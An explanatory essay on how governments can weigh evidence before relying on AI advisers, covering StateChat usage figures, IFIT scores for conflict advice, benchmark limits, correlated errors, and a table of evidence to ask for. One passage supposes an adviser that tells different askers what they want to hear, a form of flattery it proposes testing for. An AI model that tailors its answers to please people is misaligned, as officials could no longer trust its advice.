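The US State Department has published more detailed figures about its chatbot, StateChat. *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, published by TMF, the government fund that helped pay for the chatbot, reports that StateChat has reached 62,000 employees, that users save an average of two hours a week, and that 96 percent would recommend it. If all 62,000 saved two hours a week, the total would be about 6.4 million hours a year. The fund projects nearly 2 million hours for 2026, which suggests that many of the 62,000 use StateChat only a little.

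Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, describes a 2025 survey with the same 96 percent result. Staff chose whether to take part, 2,706 gave usable answers, and the department said that statistical inference from them was not appropriate. Most users probably do like StateChat, because if only 70 percent would recommend it, the survey would have reached 96 percent only if satisfied users were about ten times as likely as the others to answer.

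These figures don't measure whether StateChat made reports more accurate or decisions better. An official who doesn't check the chatbot's answers saves more time than one who does, so time savings can hide a problem. Some regular users who saved no time gave checking answers as one reason. The department has trained about 55,000 people, but staff still need to learn when to question an answer, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*. The department's guide for other agencies recommends measuring impact through surveys and focus groups (Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026)), which wouldn't show those agencies whether accuracy or decisions had improved either.

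Governments can also mistake signed agreements for settled conflicts, with or without AI. In February 2026 the White House claimed that President Trump had ended eight conflicts. In *Ending wars or making deals?*, Wise and Farquhar checked this claim against a University of Edinburgh database of peace agreements. They found 2025 agreements for only four of the eight conflicts and concluded that US mediation had not successfully ended any of them. The database leaves out unpublished deals, such as the June 2025 ceasefire between Israel and Iran, but the US and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

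Thailand and Cambodia reached five agreements in 2025, all ceasefires or closely related to one, without resolving who owned the disputed land. A mediator rewarded for each agreement would have been rewarded five times while the dispute was still open. Treaties between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda did not include the M23 rebels, who held the territory.

A planner could make a similar mistake with forecasting benchmarks. AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks, but those benchmarks don't test whether a system can judge what a government should do or predict how its rival will respond.

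### Missing, late and untested abilities

A plan may depend on an ability that AI systems don't have. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers by leading AI agents. Research papers are different from advice on treaties, and the reviewers could be wrong, but the rejections are a good reason not to infer strategic judgment from success in mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the tests regularly, so planners shouldn't treat the result as permanent.

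Two reports by the peacebuilding organisation IFIT give some more direct evidence on advice about conflicts. In *AI on the Frontline*, Freeman and Bussemaker (2025) asked six models for help with real situations in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two teams of five researchers scored the answers on ten criteria, such as whether the model had asked about the context and warned of risks. The average score was about 27 out of 100. *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports that newer versions averaged 37.1 a year later, and that none reached the pass mark of 50.

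IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that a paragraph of instructions raised the 2025 models' average score by 17.3 points, a larger gain than a year of progress had produced. The instructions told the models to follow good practices taken from the scoring criteria. ChatGPT's score rose from 24.8 to 59.7, although this test used only two of the three situations. Part of the improvement is real, because an adviser should ask about the facts before recommending anything. But the criteria measure professional habits, not what happens to people who follow the advice, so a planner who saw only the score of 59.7 could easily overestimate the model.

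The ability may also arrive only after AI systems have become dangerous, which is one of the doubts Goldhaber lists. Suppose sound advisers will arrive between one and ten years from now and dangerous abilities between one and five years from now, with every date in each range equally likely. If the two dates are independent, the advisers have a 22 percent chance of arriving first. Testing adds further delay, and if governments need two years to confirm that the advice is sound, the chance of having a tested adviser in time falls to about 6 percent.

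These ranges are invented, and one breakthrough might bring both abilities at once. But the example shows why a planner should estimate when officials could justifiably trust an adviser, as well as when a developer could build one. A plan also needs a fallback, such as inspections that don't depend on AI advice, in case the adviser isn't ready.

Finally, a system can work well in ordinary cases and fail in the rare ones that matter most. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

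Crises are even easier to miss in testing. If one case in 1,000 is a crisis, a system that gives terrible advice in every crisis and perfect advice otherwise will be right 99.9 percent of the time. A random sample of 300 cases has a 74 percent chance of including no crisis. Evaluators would have to test crises separately, using simulations or historical cases, but the next crisis might still be unlike any of them. Until a system has passed such tests, a minister could use it for routine work and require a separate human assessment in an emergency.

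### The comparison with human advisers

Supporters of AI advice can fairly reply that human advisers are judged by the same weak measures. A minister rarely scores her officials' forecasts, and she may promote people who sound confident or had one lucky success. If an AI adviser is wrong 20 percent of the time and the person it would replace is wrong 30 percent, rejecting the AI for being imperfect makes the advice worse.

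AI advisers are also easier to test than human ones in some ways. Evaluators can give an AI the same decision a hundred times with different details, or plant errors in its evidence, which would be impractical with a senior diplomat. They can also test whether its answers depend on who is asking, even if they don't know the right answer themselves. Given the same evidence, an AI company, a rival government and a group campaigning for a pause should all get the same probability that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous. If the answers differ, the adviser is telling people what they want to hear.

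Comparing error rates isn't enough, though, because many governments may use the same model. Suppose ten governments have separate human advisers, each with an independent 10 percent chance of making a serious mistake about the race. On average one government will be wrong, and there is almost no chance that all ten will be. If they all rely on one model with a 5 percent chance of making that mistake, the average falls to 0.5, but there is a 5 percent chance that every government is wrong at once and none is left to object. The real difference is smaller, because human advisers read the same reports and went to similar universities, so they share mistakes too. Governments could reduce the risk by using models from different developers and keeping some analysts who form their views without AI.

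Keeping those analysts may be difficult if officials lose practice. The AI Negotiation Forum, a group of practitioners and researchers, has been surveying negotiators about what happens to human judgment and experience as AI becomes part of their work. A survey can show whether negotiators are worried, but researchers would have to test them without AI to find out whether they have lost skill.

### Modest tools and the cost of waiting

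Much government work doesn't need deep judgment. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* lists drafting speeches and sorting consular emails among current uses of AI. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), AI users in a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis saved 5.4 percent of their time, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. Officials can compare a translation with the original, or correct a draft before sending it, so these tools can be useful even if AI turns out to give poor strategic advice.

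The boundary between routine work and judgment isn't always clear, because a system that summarises a long report has to decide what matters in it. State Department staff produced an average of 6,300 diplomatic cables a day in 2023. If a tool summarised them all and left out an important warning in one of every 1,000, officials relying on the summaries would miss about six warnings a day. The Belfer Center's list also includes detecting early signs of conflict and simulating negotiations, which need much more judgment than sorting emails.

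Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks. The Belfer Center expects AI to shorten reaction times and to reduce the influence of foreign services that fall behind. IFIT reports that local peacemakers are increasingly using AI models as advisers, so withholding a better tool may leave them with an ordinary chatbot. The case for acting early is strongest when people can notice and reverse a mistake, and weaker when a mistake could start a war or give an AI system authority that people can't take back.

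A government can also start collecting evidence right away. For a year, the minister's office could ask an AI adviser and its own officials the same questions, store both sets of answers, and base its decisions on the officials' advice. If the two sets of Brier scores typically differ by about 0.15 on a single question, the office would need about 440 independent questions, or eight or nine a week, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.02.

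### What to ask for before relying on a system

The evidence a planner needs depends on what the system will do and how quickly someone could correct its mistakes.

| Use | Evidence to ask for | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, search and summaries | Serious errors and omissions, counted against the original documents | Hours saved, number of users |
| Forecasts over weeks or months | Accuracy on the government's own questions, compared with simple rules and current advisers | Rank on a public benchmark |
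| Long-range strategic advice | Results on historical cases the model could not have known, tests with planted faults, blind comparison with human advice, and records for a later audit | Officials' approval of the memos |
| Mediation and bargaining | Each side's gain over having no deal, whether both understand the terms, and whether the deal lasts | Signatures, satisfaction |
| Treaty monitoring | Detection of staged violations, and false alarms at the number of sites it will really watch | Overall accuracy |
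| Tools for public debate | A randomised trial of whether readers become better at telling true claims from false ones, including claims their own side likes | Readers' ratings of the tool |
| Warnings about an AI race | The same answer whoever asks, tests run by rival governments, and reasons that people can check | Agreement between similar advisers |

Planners who use a model for strategic advice should also know which kinds of action it tends to favor. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measures models' diplomatic preferences. If a model recommended threats more often than other models did, the minister should know that before a crisis. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the threats would work, and a preference for caution can be as mistaken as a preference for force.

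Warning governments about an AI race is the hardest use of AI advisers to test, because no adviser can build a track record of predicting intelligence explosions. A government will also suspect any warning that would slow it down more than its rival. The adviser would be more useful if it proposed something both governments could check for themselves, such as an experiment to measure how much a current AI system can contribute to building a better model without human help.
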